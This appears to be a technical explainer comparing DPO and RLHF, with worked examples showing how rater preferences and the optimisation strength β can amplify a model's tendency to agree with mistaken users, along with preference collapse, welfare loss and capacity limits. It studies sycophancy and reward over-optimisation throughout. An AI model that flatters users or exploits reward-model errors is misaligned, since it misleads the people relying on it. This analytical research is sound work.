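The proof needs unlimited data and flexible models for different reasons. With enough ratings of enough different pairs, the labels determine the reward gaps between all the answers, and only one policy fits them. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), DPO is guaranteed to approach the RLHF optimum as comparisons accumulate only if the compared answers are also informative enough. Flexibility is necessary because the derivation lets the policy be any distribution over answers,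 whereas a network of a given size can represent only some of them. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) state that, with infinite data and exact optimisation, both methods reach the optimal policy for the true reward if the reward model can express that reward and the policy network can express that policy.

### The same result with limited data

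The derivation assumes unlimited ratings, so it may not apply to real datasets. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that holds for any number of preference pairs, however poorly they cover the possible answers. This version instead requires the reward model and the policy to have matching capacities. Each policy implies a reward for an answer, which is the log-probability it gives to the whole answer. The capacities match if the reward network can represent exactly the reward functions that the available policies imply.

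The proof first covers the case without a reference policy, where a bonus for keeping the policy's answers varied replaces the KL penalty. Direct training and reward-model training then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. The fitted reward of an answer is its log-probability under the directly trained policy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution proportional to the exponential of that reward. This distribution is the directly trained policy, which is already one of the available policies, so reinforcement learning returns it.

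Adding a reference policy, as DPO does, requires the further assumption that the network can represent the policies that would minimise the loss over all possible policies, both with and without the reference term. The theorem also assumes exact optimisation at each stage and, to keep the presentation simple, β = 1.

The proof also assumes that the minimiser is unique. If several policies fit the labels equally well, the two methods share the same set of solutions, but a run of each could end at a different one. This limits what the theorem implies about bias, because two policies could fit every rating equally well and still differ greatly in how they treat a kind of answer that no rater compared.

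The theorem requires only that both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, not that raters behave as it describes. For example, pooled ratings from people with opposed politics may not fit any single reward, but both methods would then make the same error in fitting them. They would also share the sampling error of a small dataset. If a dataset contains ten similar mixed pairs, and raters chose the agreeing answer in seven, both methods treat 70% as the raters' preference even if a larger survey would have found 50%.

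The fresh answers that the policy generates during PPO also add no information about what raters prefer, because the reward model that scores them learned about raters only from the original pairs. As Swamy and colleagues note, processing data can lose information about preferences but can't add any. If an RLHF model turns out less sycophantic than a DPO model trained on the same pairs, the difference must therefore come from how the networks generalise or how training proceeds.

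Whether the reward model and the policy have matching capacities is partly a design choice. Swamy and colleagues trained both from the same SFT checkpoint on the same data and gave the reward model one extra layer. The capacities were much further apart in OpenAI's original recipe, which, as Shi and colleagues observe, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. Shi and colleagues also prove that the two methods perform equally well when neither network can express the ideal solution, as long as both have the same limits. If both networks were too weak to tell tactful correction from agreement, they would therefore confuse the two under either method.

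### One example by both routes

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. To keep the calculation simple, let all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another. The reference policy agrees 30% of the time.

RLHF first fits the reward model. As with the answers about Donne's poem, the reward gap that best explains a 60% preference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, so we can set the reward to 0.405 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. To get the optimal policy, we multiply the reference model's probability of agreeing by exp(0.405/β), leave its probability of correcting unchanged, and divide both by their sum. The multiplier is 1.5 at β = 1 and 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7, at β = 0.1.

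| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on agreeing | 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 | 0.3 × 57.7 = 17.3 |
| Weight on correcting | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the weights, Z | 1.15 | 18.0 |
| Trained policy agrees | 39% | 96% |

DPO gets there without a separate reward. Let p be the trained policy's probability of agreeing. Since all agreeing answers are equivalent here, training multiplies the probability of each by p/0.3, and it multiplies the probability of each correcting answer by (1 − p)/0.7. The gap in implicit reward is

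$$u=\beta\log\frac{p}{0.3}-\beta\log\frac{1-p}{0.7}$$

In 60% of mixed pairs the agreeing answer is the chosen one, so the average loss is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(u)-0.4\log\sigma(-u)$$

This is lowest when σ(u) = 0.6, which means u = 0.405. Solving for the odds of agreeing gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

At the solution, the model again agrees with 39% of mistaken users at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. The average loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.673 on the way to either solution. At β = 0.1, a developer watching the loss would see it barely change while the model went from agreeing with a minority of mistaken users to agreeing with nearly all of them.

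Both methods inherit the bias here, because evenly split ratings would have left agreement at 30%. The argument is that both methods follow the raters' preferences equally, in either direction. If raters had chosen the correction 60% of the time, both methods would have reduced agreement to 22% at β = 1 and to under 1% at β = 0.1. In the test by Sharma and colleagues with well-argued falsehoods, people usually preferred the correction, so both methods would produce less sycophancy.

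The smaller β is more realistic for DPO. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that Zephyr and Tulu 2, two openly released chat models, both used 0.1, and *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) calls 0.1 the standard value. The latter paper found that 5 worked best for its own pairs, in which a model had judged its own answers and the labels were probably noisy. At β = 5, the policy in the example would agree just under 32% of the time, barely more than before. As β approaches zero, the policy always gives whichever answer has the higher reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% preference, which becomes exclusive if training maximises reward without any penalty.

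The conclusion that both methods shift behaviour equally therefore assumes that they use the same β and the same reward scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so an RLHF run that rescales its reward model's scores could differ from a DPO run with the same nominal β even if both reached their optimum.

The effect of a given tilt on the rate of agreement also depends on the starting rate. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula in which the change is proportional to the reference policy's probability of agreeing multiplied by its probability of correcting. They infer that a model confident in its knowledge, which almost never agrees with a false belief, would hardly change. That holds at β = 1, where a policy that agrees 1% of the time would move to 1.5%. At β = 0.1 the same policy would move to 37%, so a low starting rate keeps the change small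 only when optimisation is fairly weak.

### Training that stops short, and bias that was already there

Real training may not reach the optimum the argument describes. Developers stop both methods after a limited number of steps, and the reweighting formula describes PPO only when it runs close to convergence with a flexible enough model. When Swamy and colleagues tested their theorem on summarisation, further training on newly generated answers scored by a reward model beat ordinary DPO, although the theorem implies that the two should perform equally well. They compared the quality of the summaries, so the result casts doubt on the equivalence but doesn't show whether the biases differ too.

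*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* cites earlier work in which DPO rarely reversed a model's ranking of two particular answers, but this may not mean that DPO falls far short of its optimum. In that work, if the reference policy gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, the trained model usually did too. In the example, the optimum at β = 0.1 turns a 30% minority into a 96% majority, but those percentages add up the probabilities of all agreeing answers. A 60% preference at β = 0.1 changes the log-ratio between two answers by about 4, and two long answers can easily differ by more than that in log-probability because one has more words or rarer ones. A model could therefore keep most of its individual rankings and still agree with users far more often.

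The argument also doesn't show that the ratings are the only source of a model's bias. The optimal policy is the reference policy multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so it retains what the model learned from pretraining and SFT. In the example with β = 1, 30 of the final 39 percentage points were already in the reference policy. So if an RLHF model and a DPO model agree with mistaken users equally often, both may have learned the same bias from the labels, or neither may have moved far from the reference policy they shared.

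## How optimisation enlarges a small bias

In the example with the mistaken user, a 60% preference among raters raised the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 96%. That example had only two levels of reward, whereas real answers vary in many ways at once. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for the shift that works for any pattern of rewards and any behaviour, including confident wording and neutral answers. They use β for the strength of optimisation, the inverse of its meaning here, so the formulas below have 1/β where theirs have β.

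### The shift as a covariance

Take one prompt, and let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a weight, exp(r/β), and divides by Z, the average weight under the reference policy. The new rate of the behaviour is therefore the average of g times the weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives

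$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it tend to have larger weights than the reference policy's other answers, and less common if their weights tend to be smaller.

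The same result is simpler in log-odds. Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the behaviour and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it. The log-odds therefore rise by log(m₁/m₀). When all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another, this rise equals the label tilt divided by β. Any β below 1 then enlarges the bias, and the usual DPO value of 0.1 enlarges it tenfold. At β = 0.1, a tilt of 0.24, about the largest found for agreement in the hh-rlhf ratings, would raise the share of mistaken users a model agrees with from 30% to about 83%.

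A simpler rule holds when optimisation is weak. If β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the shift is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1-\bar r_0\big)$$

where p is the starting rate of the behaviour and the bars denote average rewards with and without it. Only the gap between the two averages matters. In the 60% example at β = 5, the formula gives a rise of 1.7 percentage points, which matches the exact answer. At β = 0.1 it gives a rise of 85 points from a starting rate of 30%, which is impossible, so the approximation has broken down well before the strength of optimisation that DPO often uses.

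### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds across mixed pairs. A few lopsided results can therefore outweigh many narrow ones, as in the earlier example with one exceptionally clear correction. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest. The average log-odds are then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.28, so weak optimisation makes the model agree less.

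In this example, agreement wins most of the match-ups but gets only 49.6% of the votes. Shapira and colleagues prove that even a clear majority of votes doesn't guarantee agreement a higher average reward. For any percentage below 100, they can construct a case in which raters choose agreeing answers at least that often but the average reward still favours corrections.

Under stronger optimisation, the outcome depends on why a tenth of the pairs were so lopsided. A tenth of the agreeing answers may have been awful, or a tenth of the corrections may have been superb. The average log-odds are the same in both cases, but a model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time ends up in very different places:

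| Reason for the lopsided pairs | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of agreeing answers are awful | 29.5% | 32% | 74% |
| A tenth of corrections are superb | 28% | 4% | About 0% |

Superb corrections have such large weights that they soon outweigh all other answers. Awful agreeing answers just disappear, and the remaining agreeing answers still narrowly beat the corrections. In that case, agreement falls only if β is above about 2.1. Raters who reject crude flattery but slightly prefer plausible agreement could therefore train a model to agree more often and more plausibly.

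Raters' choices may also not fit any single reward. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in average reward is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the fitted model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a tilt of 0.41 would certainly carry over to the reward, while a tilt of 0.2 might not. In a four-answer example they constructed, raters' choices favour agreement by 0.32 on average, yet the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07, an error that RLHF and DPO would both make.

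### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' evaluation set. The reward models had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that the answer is yes. For each prompt, language models wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. The reward models then scored the answers.

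On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?" On the remaining 60–70%, the corrective answers scored higher, so optimising against these reward models should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

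Part of the measured tilt may reflect style, because an instruction to support the user can also produce warmer or more assertive writing, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour, had no right answer. The researchers did not measure the ratings behind the reward models, so the tilt could have come from the raters or from the way the reward models generalised. They conjecture that ratings are more tilted when people judge answers to their own prompts, because people who hold a misconception will like seeing it confirmed. ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal is feedback of this kind, but the conjecture is untested.

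To test whether the tilt predicted behaviour, they used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N optimises more strongly for reward without changing the model. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied the method to an SFT model that had not written the scored answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction.

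This result is partly true by construction, because selecting for reward necessarily favours whatever scores highly. It is still informative, because an average gap measured on one model's answers predicted what happened among another model's top-scoring answers. The tail effects in the table above could have reversed the direction of the gap, but they did not in this test.

The only test of actual training compared the SFT model with an open-source PPO version of it, and the PPO version was more sycophantic. The test covered one pair of models, and Shapira and colleagues did not run the training or vary the ratings.

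None of the tests used DPO, but the theory covers DPO where it reaches the optimum it shares with RLHF. The covariance formula also holds throughout DPO training if r is the implicit reward, because any policy is the reference policy reweighted by its own implicit reward. The link to the ratings is less certain, because a DPO model's implicit reward for a new answer may differ from a reward model's score even if both learned from the same pairs. Best-of-N selection with a separate reward model can't measure that difference. A rise in sycophancy after DPO also doesn't prove that the labels were biased, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that this type of training can transfer sycophancy from neutral data.

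### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They look for the policy closest to the RLHF optimum, in KL divergence, among those that agree no more often than the reference policy. They prove that there is exactly one, and that the penalty it requires is

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

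In the 60% example, λ equals the label tilt exactly, 0.405, at every β, and the model still agrees 30% of the time. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts that keeps agreement from rising on average.

The method requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which users are wrong. It also does not reduce any sycophancy already in the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues did not test the method, but they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

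DPO has no separate reward to subtract the penalty from, but developers can include an equivalent term in its loss. They would add λ to the gap in implicit reward when only the chosen answer agrees with the false belief, and subtract λ when only the rejected answer does. In the 60% example, the loss is then lowest when the model's rate of agreement hasn't changed.

### Preference collapse

Optimisation can also enlarge a pooled preference that no individual rater holds. In the earlier political example, every rater prefers the answer from their own side, but the two camps together choose the neutral answer over either partisan one 61% of the time. Suppose the reference policy gives the left-wing, right-wing and neutral answers equally often. At the shared optimum, RLHF and DPO both give the neutral answer, which no rater ranks first, 44% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1.

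*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* uses the term "preference collapse" for the near-disappearance of minority preferences. The paper attributes it mainly to the KL penalty, though a very small β can also cause it. Because of this penalty, a lopsided reference policy can stay lopsided after training even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Suppose the reference policy gives one of two answers 99% of the time. If raters are evenly split, the trained policy still gives that answer 99% of the time at any β. Even if 60% of raters prefer the rarer answer, training at β = 1 barely raises its share.

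The researchers looked for lopsided reference policies in two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. They sampled two answers to each prompt and found that one was often far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more moderate. This is weak evidence that opinions collapse because, as the researchers acknowledge, a difference in the answers' length may explain a very large ratio between their probabilities.

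The paper's remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The ideal policy then gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward. If there are two possible answers and one is preferred 51% of the time, the policy gives that answer 51% of the time rather than more often. The basic version produced unnatural text, so a modified version keeps the usual penalty for answers that are improbable under the reference policy. In Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the modified version reduced the divergence between the model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. All the experiments used PPO, and the paper leaves a DPO version to future work, but its criticism of the KL penalty also applies to DPO because DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with that penalty.

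Preference matching keeps optimisation from enlarging the raters' bias, but the policy still inherits it. If 60% of raters choose answers that agree with a mistaken user, and there are as many possible agreeing answers as corrections, the matched policy agrees with 60% of mistaken users. Starting from a rate of 30%, ordinary RLHF or DPO at β = 1 would have reached only 39%.

### What users lose when their preferences differ

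A model that nearly always gives the neutral answer may serve its users well. In the political example, that answer has an average reward of 0 across raters, while each partisan answer averages −1. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how badly preference training can serve people on average when their preferences differ.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each answer gives each user a utility between 0 and 1, and that users choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with their utilities multiplied by a factor k. (They call this factor β, but it describes the raters, not the training.) At k = 5, a user who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. The welfare ratio is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve within the same KL distance of the reference policy, divided by the trained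 policy's average utility. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 2 means that users get half the average utility that was possible. Gölz and colleagues calculate the ratio for the worst possible population, with unlimited ratings.

RLHF and DPO have the same welfare ratio in this analysis because, when their penalty weights are equal, they have the same optimum no matter how much the raters disagree. Both fit one reward to all the raters' choices, as if a single "mythical user" had made them.

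Some loss is unavoidable because a choice between two answers doesn't reveal how much a person cares. Suppose k is 5 and a prompt has a committed answer and a bland one. For 20% of users, the committed answer has a utility of 1 and the bland one 0. For the other 80%, the bland answer has a utility of 0.1 and the committed one 0. Pooled choices are almost evenly split, although the average utility is 0.20 for the committed answer and only 0.08 for the bland one. If the first group were 19% of users, the bland answer would win 50.5% of comparisons. Both methods would then move the model towards it, though its average utility would still be less than half that of the committed answer.

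Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a welfare ratio below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

if each user supplies only one comparison. This is about 1.08 at k = 1 and 2.5 at k = 5. Without a limit on KL divergence, the best upper bound they prove for RLHF and DPO is the square of this figure, or about 1.17 and 6.4. For large k, the worst case for these two methods is at least about twice the unavoidable loss.

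A limit on KL divergence can make the loss grow exponentially with k. For example, suppose k = 5 and there are three answers. 97% of users get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.2 from A and 0 from B, while the other 3% get 1 from B and 0 from the others. Nearly all the comparisons in the data include C, which almost always wins. But B beats C slightly more often than A does (3.6% of the time against 3.2%), so the fitted reward ranks B above A. If the reference policy almost never gives C, and the KL limit keeps it rare, RLHF and DPO both move the model from A to B. Average utility is then 0.03, compared with 0.19 for A.

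If raters had compared A and B directly, 71% would have chosen A. The loss therefore depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those the model can give, which can happen when developers reuse ratings of another model's answers. The example also shows that disagreement doesn't always push a model towards uncontroversial answers, because almost nobody likes B.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential loss for a version of RLHF that clips the reward, which limits how extreme a score can be. Haghtalab also co-authored this paper, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Standard DPO has no separate reward to clip, so results that depend on clipping may not carry over to it.

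### Nash learning and its limits

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest welfare ratio that Gölz and colleagues show to be possible, with or without a KL limit. It fits a model that predicts which of two answers raters would choose, instead of giving each answer a score. It then looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat on average in such comparisons. In the example with three answers, this policy would favour A over B because most people do.

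Nash learning is harder to run because it has to solve a game between two policies instead of maximising a single reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a summarisation experiment in which a model trained this way beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. That is encouraging, but Nash learning optimises for winning comparisons, and the result doesn't show that users were better off on average.

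Nash learning also doesn't correct a bias that raters share. If they choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, a policy that always agrees beats every other policy, and Nash learning without a KL limit will produce it. The welfare ratio wouldn't show a problem if users enjoyed the flattery, because whatever they like counts as utility. The ratio therefore measures how well a method combines different people's preferences, not whether those preferences favour accurate answers.

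More information about users can reduce the harm from combining their preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows that, for direct methods such as DPO, full feedback from each type of user makes it possible to learn the optimal policy. But it also proves that no direct loss can do so reliably without a great deal of data.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning is optimal only if every user gets the same policy. Their method learns a policy that can answer different groups differently, and it guarantees each group the same bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average welfare ratio for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Coffee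 is a favourable case because no preference is mistaken. On a politically divisive factual question, such a policy could achieve high welfare by telling each group what it already believes.

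## When the two methods stop being equivalent

The shared optimum of DPO and RLHF depends on preference data that cover the possible answers, networks that can express the ideal reward and policy, and enough ratings to show how often people prefer one answer to another. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, so the two methods can learn different things from the same pairs. Most research on these differences measures overall quality, but a method that performs worse may still pass on less of the raters' bias.

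### Answers that nobody rated

Every policy that exact RLHF can produce minimises the DPO loss, but the reverse doesn't hold when some answers go uncompared. Xu and colleagues show this with an example of three possible answers and one comparison, in which a rater chose the first answer over the second:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer (unrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
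| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first answer with probability a and the second with probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not, so DPO could produce a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and an unrated answer the other 90%. RLHF can't, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a weight, and the unrated answer's reference probability is zero.

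The example depends on that zero, but a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Exact RLHF could then come arbitrarily close to the same 90% policy if the reward model happened to overrate the third answer enough. The single rating constrains neither that answer's reward nor its probability under DPO.

Unrated answers can change an inherited bias even when raters compare agreement and correction many times. Suppose the reference policy agrees with 30% of mistaken users, corrects 60% and gives the other 10% an evasive answer. Raters compare only agreement with correction, and choose agreement 60% of the time. At β = 1, both methods then produce 0.75 agreeing answers for each correction, but the ratings don't determine how often the model is evasive. If evasive answers get the same reward as corrections, the model agrees with 39% of mistaken users. If evasive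 answers make up half of the total, it agrees with only 21%, fewer than before training, even though raters preferred agreement. Both outcomes minimise the DPO loss. RLHF reaches the second if its reward model scores evasive answers about 2.35 higher than corrections.

In practice, the two methods may treat unrated answers differently. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, and rated only some of the pairs. DPO made some unrated answers more likely, in one case raising the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of these answers, but PPO still kept them improbable. PPO's KL penalty applies directly to any unrated answers it generates, whereas DPO's loss covers only the rated ones.

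The KL penalty doesn't fully protect RLHF, because PPO also pushes the model toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They sorted the answers generated during training by whether every token could plausibly have come next in the preference data. The ordinary reward model made the same choice as the gold model 75.9% of the time for answers that passed this test and 58.1% of the time for answers that failed, not far above chance. The share of answers that failed grew as training went on.

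*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) also explains the statistical difference between online RLHF and offline methods such as DPO mainly by coverage. Improving the match between the model and the data can help DPO a great deal. On a safety dataset, Xu and colleagues raised the share of safe answers after DPO from 55% to 72% by first fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from that dataset. When they repeatedly generated new answers, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO again, the share rose above 99%.

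Poor coverage is therefore more likely to create a new bias than to amplify one already in the ratings. It could make a model more or less sycophantic under either method. If the preference data contain few evasive answers, DPO is more likely than RLHF to make the model evasive, because its loss doesn't stop those answers from becoming more common.

### Networks with limited capacity

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods when a network can't express the ideal solution, even with unlimited data. If the reward model is accurate but the policy network is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the policy network is capable but the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because RLHF optimises for the reward model's errors. When the reward model and policy network are both limited and one can express more than the other, either method can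 do better.

They measure performance by the reward that explains the raters' choices, minus the KL penalty. If raters enjoy flattery, flattery raises that reward, so the method that performs better by this measure can be the more sycophantic one.

A limited reward model can also produce sycophancy that raters would reject. Suppose raters add 1 to the reward of a true answer and 0.2 to that of an answer that agrees with the user. Suppose also that the user is right in 80% of the pairs where one answer agrees with them and the other corrects them. Raters then favour agreement by 1.2 when the user is right and correction by 0.8 when the user is wrong. A reward model that detects agreement but not truth must give agreement the same bonus in both cases, and the bonus that best fits the ratings is about 0.74. At β = 1, RLHF with this bonus would raise agreement with mistaken users from 30% to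 47%. DPO would lower it to 16% if the policy can distinguish mistaken users from correct ones.

The opposite case, a limited policy with a capable reward model, may be more common when the two networks are the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. To match the ideal policy, a language model has to choose each token based on the scores of the answers that could follow it and how likely the reference policy would be to write them. Shi and colleagues argue that choosing tokens this way is harder to learn than scoring, so a network large enough to serve as a reward model may be too small to serve as the policy.

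Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does in that case. Let R be the set of implicit rewards that the policy network can express. With unlimited ratings, DPO finds

$$\arg\min_{r\in R}\;\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

where n_ij is the number of times raters compared answers i and j, p_ij is the share who chose i, and p_ij(r) is the share that reward r predicts. The KL divergence here measures the error in the predicted share. If R contains the raters' true reward, every error can be zero and the number of comparisons doesn't matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept some errors, and it fits the most frequently compared pairs best.

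Their example has three answers, which we can take to be a clear correction with a reward of 3, an agreeing answer with a reward of 2, and a garbled answer with a reward of 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives these answers with probabilities proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1, respectively. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Because θ is the only thing that can change, the policy can't make agreement more likely without making correction less likely.

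Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the agreeing answer and the garbled one. Raters prefer the agreeing answer, so DPO raises θ. At β = 5, agreement rises from 33% to 40%, and correction, which raters like best, falls to 27%. This lowers the average reward. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead raise correction to about 37%, because its updates depend on how changing θ affects the average reward. If most comparisons were between agreement and correction, DPO would also move towards correction.

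Raters compared every pair at least some of the time, and the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, so coverage isn't the problem here. Adding more mixed pairs doesn't always solve the problem. In the earlier case, raters choose agreement 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against an exceptionally clear tenth. If the policy can change how often it agrees but not which correction it gives, DPO fits the overall 54% preference for agreement, while RLHF uses the average reward, which slightly favours correction. With β = 0.1 and a starting agreement rate of 30%, DPO raises the rate to 69% and RLHF lowers it to 14%.

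These DPO results also depend on which pairs developers collect. If the exceptionally clear correction had appeared in half of the mixed pairs, agreement would have won only about 31% of those pairs, and DPO would have almost eliminated agreement. The RLHF result would not have changed, as long as the reward model still fitted every pair accurately.

Real language models have billions of parameters, so their limits are much less severe. Gopalan and colleagues also rely on an approximation that holds when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. They tested a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term to the implicit reward of each training answer so that DPO can fit the ratings without distorting the policy. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39% of questions on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO. The improvement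 is consistent with their diagnosis, but they didn't measure bias or compare either method with RLHF in this test.

Shi and colleagues tested the theory more directly with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a model of harmlessness as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last layers. As predicted, RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward model was accurate, and worse when the policy was capable and the reward model was limited. Online DPO collects preferences on the policy's own new answers, so the test is less direct evidence about DPO trained on fixed pairs.

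### Few ratings for each pair

Most preference datasets contain only one rating, or a few, for each pair. If the only rater chose A over B, A has a 100% win rate in the data, and no finite reward gap can match it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects DPO when each answer appears in only one pair and the policy can adjust every answer's probability separately. The gap in implicit reward grows without limit at any β, though a larger β can slow the growth.

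They also show that a policy minimises the loss in this setting if it never gives a rejected answer and gives every chosen answer some probability, however small. This allows an unusual kind of overfitting, in which the model almost never gives the answers that raters chose and instead gives answers that appear nowhere in the data.

Reward models have the same problem because they minimise the same kind of loss on the same ratings, but developers have more ways to control it. They can limit the size of the rewards or combine several reward models before training the policy, and PPO then maximises those finite rewards minus the KL penalty. DPO has to fit the ratings and keep the policy close to the reference in a single stage of training.

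Overfitting can make a bias larger or smaller, depending on β. Suppose each training prompt has one mixed pair and one rating, and raters chose agreement on 60% of the prompts. A policy that memorised which kind of answer won on each prompt would agree on 60% of those prompts at any β. In the earlier example with the same ratings, agreement at the shared optimum was 39% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. Overfitting would therefore raise agreement above the optimum at β = 1 and keep it below at β = 0.1. Its effect on new prompts would depend on how the network generalises.

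Fisch and colleagues tested a compromise between the two methods. They trained an explicit reward model on the preference data, then trained the policy so that its implicit reward gaps matched the reward model's. With unbiased preference data, this worked about as well as DPO. With biased data, it worked significantly better, particularly when they used several reward models and optimized the policy for the worst case among them. Because they trained the policy on a fixed set of answers, the result suggests that an explicit reward model can reduce the harm from biased data even without reinforcement learning.

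### How each kind of reward generalises

An explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy can generalise differently even if they start from the same network and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each calculates the reward. An explicit reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The DPO-trained policy's implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer, so when training raises it for one answer, it may stay the same or fall for a paraphrase.

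To test this, they trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The explicit rewards usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers more accurately. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit rewards did as well or better. However, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward consistently performed worse in models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters.

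DPO's policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, but this harder task doesn't explain the gap. Razin and colleagues tested the explanation with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. A solution is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, even though the language model it was computed from couldn't produce a single correct route. The explicit reward did so 98.0% of the time.

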